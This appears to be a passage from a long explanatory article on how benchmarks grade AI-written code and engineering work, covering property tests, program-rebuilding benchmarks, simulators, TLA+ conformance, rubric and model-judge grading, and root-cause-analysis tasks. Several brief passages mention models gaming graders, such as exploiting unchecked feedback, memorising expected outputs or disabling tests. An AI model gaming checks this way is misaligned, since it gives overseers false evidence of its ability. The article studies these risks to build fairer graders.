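A small change can repair the faulty LiveCodeBench problem. A checker can test whether N is the smallest positive n for which Aⁿ − 1 is a multiple of M, instead of comparing a program's pair (A, M) with a stored answer. For N = 3, suppose one program returns (4, 9) and another returns (2, 7). For the first pair, the checker computes 4 − 1 = 3, 16 − 1 = 15 and 64 − 1 = 63, and only 63 is a multiple of 9. For the second, it computes 1, 3 and 7, and only 7 is a multiple of 7, so both answers pass. For large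 N, the checker can save time by confirming that Aⁿ − 1 is a multiple of M when n = N, but not when n = N/p for any prime p that divides N.

Such a checker can contain a mistake, which would affect every submission. Some answers are also hard to check. If the task is to find the shortest route between two towns, a checker can easily confirm that the submitted route exists and measure its length, but it can't rule out a shorter one without solving the problem too.

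A property test extends this idea by generating many random inputs and checking conditions that every correct output must satisfy. For the slow-request report, it could generate several hundred lists of requests with distinct page names, then check that the report includes every page slower than 500 milliseconds and no other page. Both `slow_requests` and `find_slow` would pass, with or without a heading, if the test could call them by the same name. The version with its limit mistyped as 800 would fail as soon as a list included a request of, say, 640 milliseconds.

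The test needs both conditions, because an empty report would meet the one that excludes fast pages, and a report of every request would meet the one that requires all the slow ones. A report that lists the right pages with the wrong durations would still pass, so the author would need to add a condition that checks durations.

These tests still need a way to call the submitted code. The simplest way is to put the function's name in the prompt. The prompts in Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* read like ordinary messages and leave such names out. After a model submits its work, an AI agent uses expert-designed recipes to write behavioural tests that fit that solution. This should prevent failures over arbitrary names, but two submissions may get different tests, and the agent may write a bad test.

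### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

If a working program already exists, a grader can run it to get the expected result for any input. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for tasks based on 200 open-source command-line programs, from small utilities to the video tool FFmpeg. The model receives the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It then has six hours, without internet access, to write new source code that behaves the same way, using any programming language and organising the code as it likes.

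To create the hidden tests, an AI agent with access to the original source code ran each program on varied inputs and recorded the results. The researchers discarded tests that the original program didn't pass reliably or that a dummy program passed. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. In a sample of 100 projects, the hidden tests ran 79.7 percent of the original code's lines on average, compared with 56.8 percent for the projects' own tests.

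A task counts as resolved only if the submission passes every test. When ProgramBench launched in May 2026, none of the nine models tested had resolved a task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 percent of the tests on 3 percent of tasks. About a week later, GPT-5.5 resolved cmatrix, which displays an animation in the terminal. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), Yang notes that GPT-5.5 wrote its version entirely in Python, unlike the original. Tests that call the original's internal functions couldn't have graded that solution. But according to the blog post *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026), the cmatrix tests mostly check command-line arguments and barely check the animation, so a pass is weak evidence that the animation is right.

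The zero scores at launch started a dispute over whether the tasks were possible. Yang and colleagues argue that a model can discover any behaviour the tests expect by running the same command on the original program. They also report that an audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used an undocumented option or subcommand. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a counterexample from seqtk, a tool for biological sequences. The seqtk tests use two subcommands that the post's author could not find in the documentation given to the model. One is `kfreq`, which counts short sequences.

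If the post is right about seqtk, the audit missed at least one case. Running a program shows what a command does only if you know the command exists. A model could in principle try all of the nearly 12 million five-letter names, but finding `kfreq` that way would show persistence more than engineering skill. Yang and colleagues call any solution that fails a test "definitively incorrect". That is true if the task is to copy the program completely, but a solution without `kfreq` may still do everything a competent engineer could have discovered.

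Because every test must pass, one undiscoverable command makes a task practically impossible. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about what the models can do. But undiscoverable commands don't easily explain why even the best model passed at least 95 percent of the tests on so few tasks. They would have to account for more than 5 percent of the tests on nearly every task, and the post documents only one such program. Most submissions were probably also incomplete in ordinary ways.

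A commenter on the post raised a different concern, that the test suites list many ignored tests which the original program fails. One task had 79, or about a tenth of its tests. Ignoring them is right, since a faithful copy would fail them too, but so many bad tests suggest that the agent's other tests need careful checking. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks based on the same premise, adds controls for fairness, duplicate tests and faulty environments.

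In *MirrorCode*, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, models also have to rebuild programs that they can run but not read, and the rebuilt program's output must match the original's exactly. Here, the models receive example tests, which reduce the guessing by showing what the program has to cover. Epoch AI holds back about 34 percent of the tests on average so that a model can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table.

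The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 had the top score on MirrorCode, 56 percent, when the benchmark was released, whereas the same model resolved no tasks at ProgramBench's launch. MirrorCode's clearer scope is only one possible reason for the gap. The two benchmarks also use different programs, and MirrorCode lets models run the visible tests as they work and use far more computation. An average ProgramBench run by Opus 4.7 cost $3.81, while one run on a large MirrorCode task cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days.

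Comparing a submission with an existing program also turns the original's bugs into requirements and misses anything that doesn't show in the output. Yang and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that a submission could pass while running many times more slowly than the original.

### Measuring a design in a simulator

An engineer who designs a heating controller or a metal bracket usually has no finished version to copy. The client provides a specification, and a simulator can test whether a design meets it.

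Suppose the temperature y of a tank follows 10 dy/dt = −y + u, where time is in minutes and u is the heater's power. A simple controller sets u = k(r − y), where r is the target temperature and k is a number the engineer chooses. If the tank starts at zero, its temperature settles after about 40/(1 + k) minutes and falls short of the target by a fraction 1/(1 + k). The specification allows up to five minutes for settling and a shortfall of up to 10 percent, and the heater can supply at most 20 units of power per degree of target temperature. Any k from 9 to 20 meets these limits. A grader that simulates the tank would accept all these values, but one that requires an exact match with a reference value of 12 would reject every other one.

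*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses this approach for EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 tasks in nine fields, including control systems, robotics, structures and computer hardware. The model returns its design in a fixed format that the researchers supply. A program extracts the design, runs a simulation or other checks, and returns a pass or fail, a score from 0 to 100 and a log. For example, a stable controller that meets only some of its performance requirements might earn 20 points. Every task also has a reference design, which proves that the specification can be met, but the model's design doesn't have to match it.

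OpenAI's o3 had the highest pass rate, 34.4 percent over three attempts per task, and GPT-4o had 15.7 percent. No model passed any of the five tasks on analog integrated circuits. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't reflect what current models can do.

The log was also useful as feedback. On a subset of 71 tasks, the researchers gave models their previous design, its score and the log, then asked for an improved version. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60 percent. Using this feedback is legitimate, since engineers also revise designs after a simulation. But the same program provides the feedback and determines whether the final design passes, so a model could also learn to exploit anything the program fails to check.

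A simulator also simplifies the world. The tank equation assumes the water is the same temperature everywhere, so a controller that passes could still perform badly in a tank with a cold corner. Access to software can also be an obstacle, since 34 of the EngDesign tasks need specialised tools such as MATLAB.

### Replaying what a real system did

A recording of a real system can serve as the standard when the task is to describe that system. Engineers who build databases and operating systems sometimes write a formal specification, which precisely describes the states a system can be in and the actions that move it between them. A program called a model checker can then search these states for rare faults, such as two threads (parallel strands of a program) holding the same lock.

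In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to specify eleven real systems in TLA+, a language widely used for such specifications. The systems range from a simple lock in an operating system to etcd and ZooKeeper, which help groups of servers coordinate. Two engineers could describe the same system with different names and levels of detail, so the benchmark has no reference specification to match. It grades each submission at four levels.

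An article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, gives results for newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1:

| Level | What the grader measures | Recent results |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Whether the specification is valid TLA+ | Nearly 100% for most models |
| Execution | The share of its actions that run without an error | 30% to 92% |
| Conformance | How well its actions match recorded steps of the real system | About 46% on average |
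| Invariants | The share of required properties that hold in the states explored | About 41% on average |

To measure conformance, the researchers add logging to the real system and run it. They split the log into single steps, each consisting of the state before, the action and the state after. The model checker then tests whether the submitted specification allows each step. The pass rate for each action shows where the specification and the system differ.

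Claude Sonnet's specification of ZooKeeper's leader election shows what testing behaviour can reveal. In the real code, a server keeps only the latest vote from each other server, so a new vote replaces the old one. Claude's specification kept both, which could lead to vote counts that never occur in ZooKeeper. It also blocked any message from a later election round than the server's own. In every election, real servers respond to such messages by updating their round number and then processing the message. The specification was valid TLA+ and looked like a textbook description of an election, but it didn't match how ZooKeeper behaves.

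A single pass-or-fail grade would hide the difference between a misunderstanding of the system and a misplaced symbol. In the 2025 tests on etcd, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 would both have failed. GPT-5's specification wasn't valid TLA+. Sonnet 4's was valid but scored only 25 percent on execution and 8 percent on conformance. GPT-5's might have needed only a few corrections to its notation, while Sonnet 4's needed a revised description of how the system works.

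Sonnet 4 nevertheless scored 69 percent on invariants, which shows why the levels have to be used together. A specification that does almost nothing will break few safety rules. For instance, if no thread ever takes the lock, two threads can't hold it at once. Conformance exposes this fault, because the recording contains steps that the specification can't perform. A specification that allowed every step would match any recording, but it would fail on invariants because it would let two threads hold the lock at once.

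The grader uses a language model to match the names in a submission to those in the real system. To check that this doesn't penalise different wording, Cheng and colleagues took known-correct specifications of etcd and the lock and made ten versions with different names and levels of detail. All ten received full marks. This is good evidence that the grader doesn't reject correct work, but it is limited to two systems.

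Recordings can also miss some actions. In one run, the real system never made a particular kind of lock request, so the grader had no steps for testing it. Better coverage requires more varied recordings. Adding a system also takes work, and one researcher needed four days to add etcd.

The averages in the table are for language models that write a specification directly. The SIGOPS article reports that Specula, an agent its team is developing to write specifications, achieves full conformance and invariant scores on all the current tasks. The benchmark can therefore no longer distinguish Specula from a better agent, although its levels still help diagnose weaker ones.

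### A fairer tracing test

OTelBench's tests can use a similar method, because a trace also records what a system did. The test for the client that makes a search, a successful fetch and a failed fetch requires a count of two trace IDs. A fairer test would instead check for the properties that make traces useful to an engineer and award points for each.

The grader first needs to know which spans belong to which request. A small recorder between the client and the server can note each request's timing, status and trace context, so the grader doesn't have to rely on span names. It then checks four things:

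- Each of the three requests has a client span and a server span, at five points per span.
- Each server span descends from the client span of the same request and shares its trace ID, at ten points per request.
- The failed fetch is in a different trace from the search and from the first fetch, at 15 points for each separation.
- A span for the failed fetch records the 404 error, at ten points.

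Keeping two requests' traces separate earns points only if both requests have properly linked spans. Otherwise, a submission with no tracing would earn 30 points because it has no traces to mix, just as a specification in which nothing happens satisfies safety rules.

To pass, a submission needs at least 80 points and must not combine the failed fetch with either of the other requests. Suppose three programmers submit solutions. The first creates a separate, properly linked trace for each request. The second accidentally reuses an old context and puts everything in one trace. The third gives the search its own trace but opens a single span around both fetches.

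| | Three linked traces | One merged trace | Two traces, wrongly grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old rule: exactly two trace IDs** | **Fail** | **Fail** | **Pass** |
| Required spans (30) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Client and server spans linked (30) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Failed fetch apart from search (15) | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Failed fetch apart from first fetch (15) | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Error recorded (10) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
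| Total | 100 | 70 | 85 |
| **New rule** | **Pass** | **Fail** | **Fail** |

Grading by the number of trace IDs alone gives one false pass and one false failure, although Quesma's other checks might catch the wrong grouping. The new test also distinguishes between programs with the same number of trace IDs. A program that traces only the server produces three, like the first submission, but it gets just 25 points. The extra start-up trace in Java doesn't lower the score, because it doesn't affect any of the three requests.

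The prompt also has to state that separate user actions need separate traces and that the invalid lookup is a separate action, because a programmer could reasonably put a short test program in a single trace. If the benchmark's developers also want the search and the first fetch to share a trace, they should add that to the prompt and give it points. The submission with three traces would then lose those points, but the grader would still count its requests as properly linked.

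The weights are a matter of judgement, and another engineer might value the error record more. The test is also easy to extend to fifty customers searching at the same time. The correct number of traces depends on how each programmer divides the work, but separate actions must still not be mixed. This larger test would be more likely to catch context leaking from one customer's request into another's, which a short run of three sequential requests can miss.

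### When the exact form is the requirement

Some details that look arbitrary are essential because other software depends on them. OpenTelemetry normally passes trace context in an HTTP header named `traceparent`. If a client sent it under another name, a server that reads only the standard header would ignore it and start a new trace. A test can therefore require the exact header. The same applies to a file format that other programs read or a public function that they call.

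MirrorCode's requirement for identical output has a similar justification, since scripts often read what command-line programs print, and an extra space can break those scripts. The requirement is also stated in the rules, and the model can run the original program to see the expected output.

Terminal-Bench is a collection of tasks for agents that work in a Linux terminal. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), its `query-optimize` task failed any submission that changed even one byte of the database file, although the instructions never mentioned this requirement. Protecting the data is reasonable, but a database program can reorganise a file without changing any record. The benchmark's developers could either state that the file must remain identical or check that the records are the same. An audit found that 28 tasks, about a third of the benchmark, needed repair. In 57 percent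 of those tasks, the instructions didn't match the checks.

A developer can decide whether a detail matters by asking what would break if it were different. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* suggests testing this by running software that depends on the rebuilt program. If that software still works, the difference may be harmless. This approach can miss a rarely used feature, but it gives a practical reason for each strict check.

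A strict check also needs an accurate prompt. If the format depends on individual spaces, the prompt should include an example, and the developers should confirm that the example passes the hidden test. This step would have exposed the contradiction in the `TocEntry.to_markdown()` task.

### Gates and partial credit

The tracing test's rule against mixing user actions is a gate, meaning a submission must meet it regardless of its other points. Without this gate, the wrongly grouped submission would pass with 85 points, even though it gives an engineer a false picture of what happened.

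Some gates exist because later checks depend on them. SysMoBench doesn't test conformance for a specification with invalid syntax, since the model checker can't run it. Other gates exist because one fault makes the work unacceptable, such as a small version of Git that deletes files outside the project, even if its other commands work. A developer choosing gates can ask whether a user would reject the work for a particular fault alone. If the user would accept the work and repair the fault later, partial credit is more informative.

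By that standard, requiring a program to pass every test is often too severe. In MirrorCode, the best versions of gotree, a toolkit for evolutionary trees with about 16,000 lines of code, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a command for date annotations. Epoch AI doesn't count the task as solved under its strict rule, but it considers the programs nearly perfect, and users who don't need that command would probably agree.

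The share of tests passed can mislead in the other direction. Yang and colleagues warn that a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, and that the share doesn't reliably reflect how much of a program works. An agent may have written 200 tests for one minor option and five for the program's main purpose. Weighting the tests can correct for this only if someone has judged which functions matter.

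*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) shows how much the share of tests passed can differ from the share of products that fully work. In this benchmark, which the coding platform Replit uses to choose its models, agents build 17 web products through 241 feature requests. An AI agent then tests each finished product in a browser, following an average of 32 test plans per product (544 in total). The three strongest models passed up to 98 percent of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65 percent of builds. If one plan in 50 failed independently of the others, only about half of the builds would fully work, so the failures appear to cluster in certain builds. The stricter figure is more useful to a customer who needs a finished product, but a developer who wants to improve the agent needs to know which plans failed.

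Gates also make grading errors more serious. A faulty five-point check takes five points from a correct submission, but a faulty gate fails it outright. If each of ten independent gates wrongly rejects 2 percent of correct work, together they reject about 18 percent. Benchmark designers should therefore use few gates and test them more thoroughly than other checks, including on correct solutions that differ from the reference.

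## Grading with rubrics, by people and by models

METR's maintainers rejected some working patches for faults that tests don't measure and a reader has to judge. A rubric gives readers a list of weighted criteria, so that they all look for the same things and their judgements add up to a score.

### How a rubric produces a score

The simplest rubric asks yes-or-no questions. Each criterion has a weight w, the weights add up to 1, and s is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The score is the weighted sum

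S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

Long rubrics often take the form of a tree of criteria. The best-known example is *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published AI research. The branches divide the work into parts, and the grader answers yes or no only at the leaves. A leaf's share of the total is the product of the weights on the path to it.

Take the two correct versions of the slow-request report. `slow_requests` returns "/cart: 812 ms", while `find_slow` returns the heading "Slow requests: 1" and the line "/cart took 0.81 s". A reviewer might grade them like this:

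| Branch (weight) | Criterion (weight within the branch) | Share of total | `slow_requests` | `find_slow` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection (0.5) | Includes every request slower than 500 ms (0.5) | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Selection (0.5) | Includes no other request (0.5) | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Report (0.4) | Tells the reader what it lists (0.75) | 0.30 | No | Yes |
| Report (0.4) | Gives durations to the millisecond (0.25) | 0.10 | Yes | No |
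| Code (0.1) | Has a comment explaining the function (1) | 0.10 | No | No |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | **0.60** | **0.80** |

Unlike the hidden test, the rubric gives both functions full marks for selecting the right requests, the part of the task that the prompt specifies, and then scores them on quality. The quality scores partly reflect the rubric author's taste. Swapping the weights of the two criteria for the report would give `slow_requests` 0.80 and `find_slow` 0.60.

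### Criteria written by an agent that has read the code

Writing a separate rubric for each of several hundred tasks would take experts a long time. *Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) gives the job to an AI agent. The agent receives the issue and the full repository, explores the code as a developer would, and writes weighted criteria in four groups. The groups cover whether the patch changes the right files and no more than necessary, whether it does what the issue asks, whether it avoids shortcuts such as disabling tests, and whether it will run. A second model, the judge, then reads each patch and answers yes or no to each criterion without running the code.

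The researchers, who work at the data company Scale AI, tried this on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using patches from two open-weight Qwen3 models. The rubric scores had an ROC-AUC of 0.886 against the hidden tests, which means that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one about 89 percent of the time.

Patches for easy tasks tend both to pass and to look good, so a judge could do fairly well on this measure without being able to rank patches for the same task. A second experiment tested that ability by having the rubric select one of 16 patches that Qwen3-Coder wrote for each task. The selected patch passed the hidden tests on 54.2 percent of tasks, 4.0 percentage points more than with a trained patch classifier and 4.6 points more than with a method that favors patches similar to an agent-written reference patch. The gains for the other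 model, Qwen3-32B, were 3.5 and 5.6 points.

Some of this comes from the agent reading the repository. When it wrote its criteria from the issue alone, the pass rate of the selected patches was 1.4 points lower for Qwen3-Coder and 4.0 points lower for Qwen3-32B.

The hidden tests are sometimes wrong, so even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with them. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below the rubric's threshold for acceptance. Of these patches, 54 percent scored low for a substantive reason, such as suppressing a symptom without fixing the underlying bug or missing an edge case that the tests didn't cover.

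In the other 46 percent, then, a patch lost marks without a substantive reason. A rubric of this kind shouldn't overrule the tests, because its objections to passing patches are right only slightly more often than wrong. But it would be a good way to choose which passing patches an engineer should read.

### Longer rubrics and better rubrics

The strongest models in this study wrote more than 20 criteria per task, while Qwen3-32B wrote about ten, and the stronger models' rubrics selected better patches. Raghavendra and colleagues argue that a longer list distinguishes a patch that meets 18 of 22 criteria from one that meets 15. But strong models may also write better criteria, so the result doesn't show that length alone helps.

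*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, compares five ways of having a model grade open-ended work. The simplest puts the whole rubric into one prompt and asks for one mark. In the second, a model first rewrites the rubric; in the third, the grader considers one item at a time; in the fourth, a model converts the rubric into a weighted tree; and in the fifth, a program searches for a better prompt. The researchers compared the resulting marks with human graders' marks on school essays, responses to harmful requests, written answers about biology, and logs of agents that tried to order DNA through a supplier's software interface. None of these tasks involves grading code, though the DNA task comes fairly close to engineering.

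The single prompt did best. It reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to the baseline graders, but this is little evidence about prompting, because the baseline graders used the same prompt on smaller models. The evidence for simplicity comes from comparing the five methods. The weighted tree consistently did worse than simpler approaches, and the rewritten and optimised prompts often introduced noise. Grading one item at a time may help small models or suit long lists, but it had no consistent advantage.

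This is compatible with the results on SWE-bench Verified. Dev and colleagues' tree breaks up a rubric that the judge could already read in full, so it adds no information, whereas an agent that has searched the repository can give the judge information about the task that it would not otherwise have. The RAND study also used GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, smaller versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and newer models may handle a complicated rubric better.

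Who writes a rubric may matter more than how long it is. In *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026), agents turned designs made in Figma into working web pages. Three model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, read the records of 92 runs and scored how each agent had worked, on a scale from 1 to 5. They scored the runs once with eight rubrics written by a model and once with four written by experienced front-end engineers.

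Gupta and Chandwani measured the judges' agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 0 when two graders agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The version used here gives large differences between marks more weight than small ones. It averaged 0.46 with the model's rubrics and 0.60 with the engineers'.

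The engineers wrote criteria about events that a judge can find in the record, such as whether the agent created a file of shared colours and styles before it built the page's components. This probably helped judges agree. They agreed most about whether the agent had checked its build (0.67) and least about how well it had structured the components (0.34), which takes more interpretation.

But both the number of rubrics and who wrote them changed, and either change could have produced the improvement. Nearly all of the improvement came from the Gemini judge agreeing more with the other two, since agreement between the Claude and GPT judges only rose from 0.63 to 0.64.

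Agreement among models is also a poor substitute for accuracy. On individual runs, kappa between the model judges and a human expert was 0.08 for the finished pages and 0.06 for the way the agents had worked. Some of this disagreement could arise because one side marks more generously throughout. Over many runs, however, the expert and the judges placed the same agent last. Model judges may therefore be good enough to tell a weak agent from a strong one, but their mark for a single piece of work is a very unreliable guide to what this expert thought of it.

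### Blind comparison and work that no test can score

Experts can also compare pieces of work instead of marking each one. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) draws its tasks from many occupations. For each task, people with experience in the occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, so their opinions of AI don't affect the result. A model doesn't have to match a reference solution, so an unusual approach can win.

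In a smaller exercise of this sort, LH-Bench had one expert make 135 blind comparisons between web pages that agents had built. Codex with GPT-5.2 won 56.8 percent of its comparisons, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 55.1 percent, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro 31.1 percent. The model judges had scored Claude Code slightly higher than Codex for its way of working. The expert's choices show no clear difference between the two, which is a reason to ignore small gaps in rubric scores.

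The same expert also scored the pages from 1 to 5, where 4 meant the page needed one more short period of engineering work and 5 meant it was ready to use. Only 60 percent of the winning pages got a 4 or a 5. Comparison shows which of two results is better, but both may be unusable. GDPval avoids part of this problem because the competing work comes from a professional, so a win means more than a win over another agent.

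Some research tasks, such as designing new AI evaluations, have no professional's answer to compare with. METR's own researchers scored that task for the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America reports that METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is a standard held by professional evaluation designers.

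Such a scale can show progress that a yes-or-no question would not, since METR's staff found none of the designs useful. An evaluation can apparently meet the standard without being one that METR would want. The labels also depend on the researchers applying the same standard from year to year, and nobody can convert them into a pass rate to compare with a coding score. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

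In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Philosophy is very different from software, but the result is a warning about using models to grade qualities that nobody can check by running code.

### Length, polish and family resemblance

Dev and colleagues list three known biases of model judges, which may prefer longer answers, answers in a particular position, or answers produced by the same model. Marking one submission at a time removes position bias. Yes-or-no criteria should reduce the advantage of length, because additional text earns no marks unless it satisfies another criterion. A judge may still be more likely to mark a criterion as met when the answer is confident and detailed.

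LH-Bench reports evidence of a related preference for polish in a model judge. In its second set of tasks, agents made teaching videos, animations and presentations. Human specialists preferred Codex and Gemini CLI equally often, in 34.2 percent of each agent's comparisons. The model judge preferred Codex in a similar 33.9 percent, but Gemini CLI in 49.2 percent. Gupta and Chandwani suspect that the judge put production polish above accurate content.

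Another possible explanation is that the judge favoured its own style, since it was Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model Gemini CLI was running. The study can't separate the two explanations because it used only one judge for this comparison.

Gupta and Chandwani also tried a scale with five points instead of three. The judge's choices then matched the specialists' in 52.0 percent of comparisons, up from 46.5, largely because the judge produced fewer ties. Most of the bias remained, with Gemini CLI's win rate falling only from 49.2 to 47.8 percent.

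Using judges from several model families is a better safeguard against self-preference. In the web-page tasks, the Claude judge put Claude Code 0.26 points ahead of Codex, the GPT judge put it 0.10 ahead, and the Gemini judge put it 0.01 behind. Claude Code's average lead was 0.11. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, so they only hint that the Claude judge favoured its own family. The Gemini judge didn't favour its own family here, since it put Gemini CLI last, as the others did. Averaging the judges' scores limits the influence of one biased judge, but it can't correct a bias towards polish that they all share.

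### Criteria that describe one solution

A rubric can bring back the strictness it was meant to replace. Suppose its author is looking at `slow_requests` and writes "Each line has the form `path: N ms`" instead of "Tells the reader what it lists". The score of `slow_requests` rises from 0.60 to 0.90 and that of `find_slow` falls from 0.80 to 0.50, although neither function has changed.

Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that some of their agents' criteria require details that correctness doesn't. Their own example of a good criterion, for an issue in Django, comes close to doing this. It would require the patch to change the file `django/db/models/query.py` and to preserve an existing interface. They contrast it with a criterion that requires a change to "the right code path", which leaves the judge to work out what that is. The specific version is easier to apply, but if the fault could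 also be fixed in another file, judges would all mark down correct patches that fixed it there.

The researchers suggest that people review the criteria before use, but they give no figures for how much this would help. Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* describes a check that needs less labour. Faros, a company that sells rubric-based scoring of code, grades the official fix with the same rubric and treats the rubric as faulty if the fix scores badly. The check found two bad rubrics among 152 disputed patches.

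The check is sensible, but it misses criteria that copy the reference solution, because that solution always satisfies them. A second correct solution, written by someone who hasn't seen the first, would expose the fault, as `find_slow` does here.

Criteria about how an agent works need similar care. An agent in LH-Bench loses marks if it builds components before collecting the design's colours and styles, even if the page turns out well. The agents are told about this requirement in the engineers' written instructions before they start. Without that notice, the rubric would penalise agents for having different habits.

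### Weights that nobody has justified

Someone also has to choose the weights, such as 0.30 for a clear heading and 0.10 for exact durations, and in the example that choice determines which function ranks higher. Dev and colleagues set the weights in their tree from data, using a search program that adjusted them until the grades came as close as possible to the intended marks on 85 artificial examples. A person then reviewed the result and found nothing to change. The tree still did worse than the plain rubric in a single prompt.

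In this study, the fitted weights looked reasonable but didn't improve the grades, perhaps because real work differs from artificial examples. Eighty-five examples are also few for a tree with many branches, and better data might give a better result.

A benchmark's developers can at least show how much the ranking depends on the weights by publishing the score for each criterion and recalculating it with other plausible weights. Gupta and Chandwani publish separate scores for each rubric. Gemini CLI came last overall but was the best of the three at checking its builds, with 3.45 out of 5 against 3.21 for Claude Code and 2.97 for Codex. A team that cared mostly about builds would rank the agents differently.

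### High scores for code that does not run

If the last line of `find_slow` were `return reports` instead of `return report`, the function would crash every time. A judge that read the code and missed the extra letter would still give it 0.80.

Faros AI offers a lead on how this happens in practice. Its judge graded several hundred patches for about 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks without running them. Faros then examined the 152 patches that had failed the hidden tests but scored above the average of those that passed, and a model sorted them by cause:

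| What was wrong, according to Faros | Share of the 152 patches |
|---|---|
| Near miss: the right fix, with an incidental error such as a broken import | 47% |
| Nothing: a working solution with a different design | 23% |
| Broken code that the judge should have noticed | 12% |
| Unfinished or placeholder code | 9% |
| The fix works but breaks something else | 7% |
| A faulty rubric | 1% |

Faros attributes about a fifth of the cases to its judge and counts the near misses as a success for graded scoring, because a pass-or-fail test can't distinguish them from an empty submission. That is a fair point when researchers are comparing models on tasks that most of them fail. But the boundary between the two groups is unclear, because code with a broken import may not run, and Faros also lists broken imports among the errors its judge should have noticed. On a stricter view, the hidden tests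 correctly failed about three-quarters of these patches.

The company has a commercial interest in the first reading, and the labels come from another model's judgement. The figures are a reason to test rubric graders on broken code, but they don't show how often such graders misjudge it. Faros also tried to find faulty benchmark tasks by looking for disagreement between its rubric and the tests. It reports that this didn't work because the two methods disagree on every near miss.

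LH-Bench also shows that a good score doesn't guarantee a working result. Codex scored 3.16 for its way of working and Gemini CLI scored 2.80, but Codex deployed its pages in only 21 of 34 runs, while Gemini CLI did so in all 30. The expert also preferred Codex's pages, so its higher score had some basis. A company that wanted to produce pages without supervision would still need to know that Codex failed to deploy them in 13 runs.

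The obvious remedy is to run the code before anyone grades it and give zero to any function that fails. Calling the misspelled `find_slow` once would reduce its score from 0.80 to zero and leave the scores of both working functions unchanged. Gupta and Chandwani likewise use a program to check that each page builds and opens, separately from the judges' marks.

Adding a gate removes much of what makes these graders attractive. Raghavendra and colleagues avoid running patches because doing so requires a separate environment for each task, with the right software installed. Faros grades old work from its customers' projects, for which a working environment often no longer exists. When the code can't be run, a high score means only that it looks right to a model that has read it.

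## Finding faults from traces and logs

Benchmark developers can avoid having to judge code by testing diagnosis instead. They break a working system on purpose and give the model the logs, metrics and traces from that period, sometimes with the source code. The model has to name the root cause, meaning the fault that set off the incident, rather than a symptom. A Hacker News user proposed this kind of task in place of OTelBench's, and several research groups have built benchmarks that use it.

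### Building a task from a broken system

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated the whole process in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*. They chose TrainTicket, an open-source ticket-booking site made up of 50 microservices, which are small programs that call one another over a network. In a system that large, a fault in one service can show up as errors several calls away.

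A system without users emits little telemetry, so the next step is to generate traffic. One older dataset for the same site averaged about one request every eight seconds, which leaves few traces to compare. Fang and colleagues simulated customers whose activity keeps changing, then injected 31 types of fault, including network, resource and code faults, at randomly sampled places.

Many injected faults, like a delay in a service that nobody is calling, do no visible harm. Fang and colleagues therefore kept a case only if it measurably worsened something users would notice, such as the success rate or response time. This check left 1,430 of the 9,152 injections, about 16 percent, and eliminated six of the 31 fault types.

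The developers also need telemetry from before the fault, because an error rate means little to someone who doesn't know the normal rate. They also have to remove anything that gives the answer away. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted cases from eight public datasets into one collection, RCAtlas, and deleted the injection tools' programs and log lines.

The developers can then write the answer key easily, since they know what they broke, where and when. Fang and colleagues label each fault at several levels, so a fault in one function also counts as a fault in the service that contains it.

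In one RCAtlas case, the network address of an online shop's inventory service no longer leads to any running program. The cart service's calls to that address are refused, so it returns errors that customers see on the front page. The inventory service reports no errors because no requests reach it.

One agent, which wrote its own database queries, first counted failed calls and found that the cart was failing. It then found 1,291 log lines showing refused connections from the cart to the inventory address, saw that requests to inventory had fallen from about 1,450 a minute to zero, and correctly answered "inventory". Another agent, mABC, which follows a fixed procedure that traces calls downwards from the front page, blamed the cart because it inspected only the calls that services were still receiving.

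### A narrower answer, but not always a single one

Two engineers could investigate this incident with different queries and still give the same one-word answer, which is the main advantage over grading an implementation. The developers can also list the possible components in the prompt, so nobody fails for calling the service by another name.

A short list makes guessing easier, though. In the median case that Bi and colleagues tested, a randomly picked component would be right about 3 percent of the time. RCAEval, one of the datasets they used, puts all its faults into five services per system, so a random guess limited to those five would be right one time in five.

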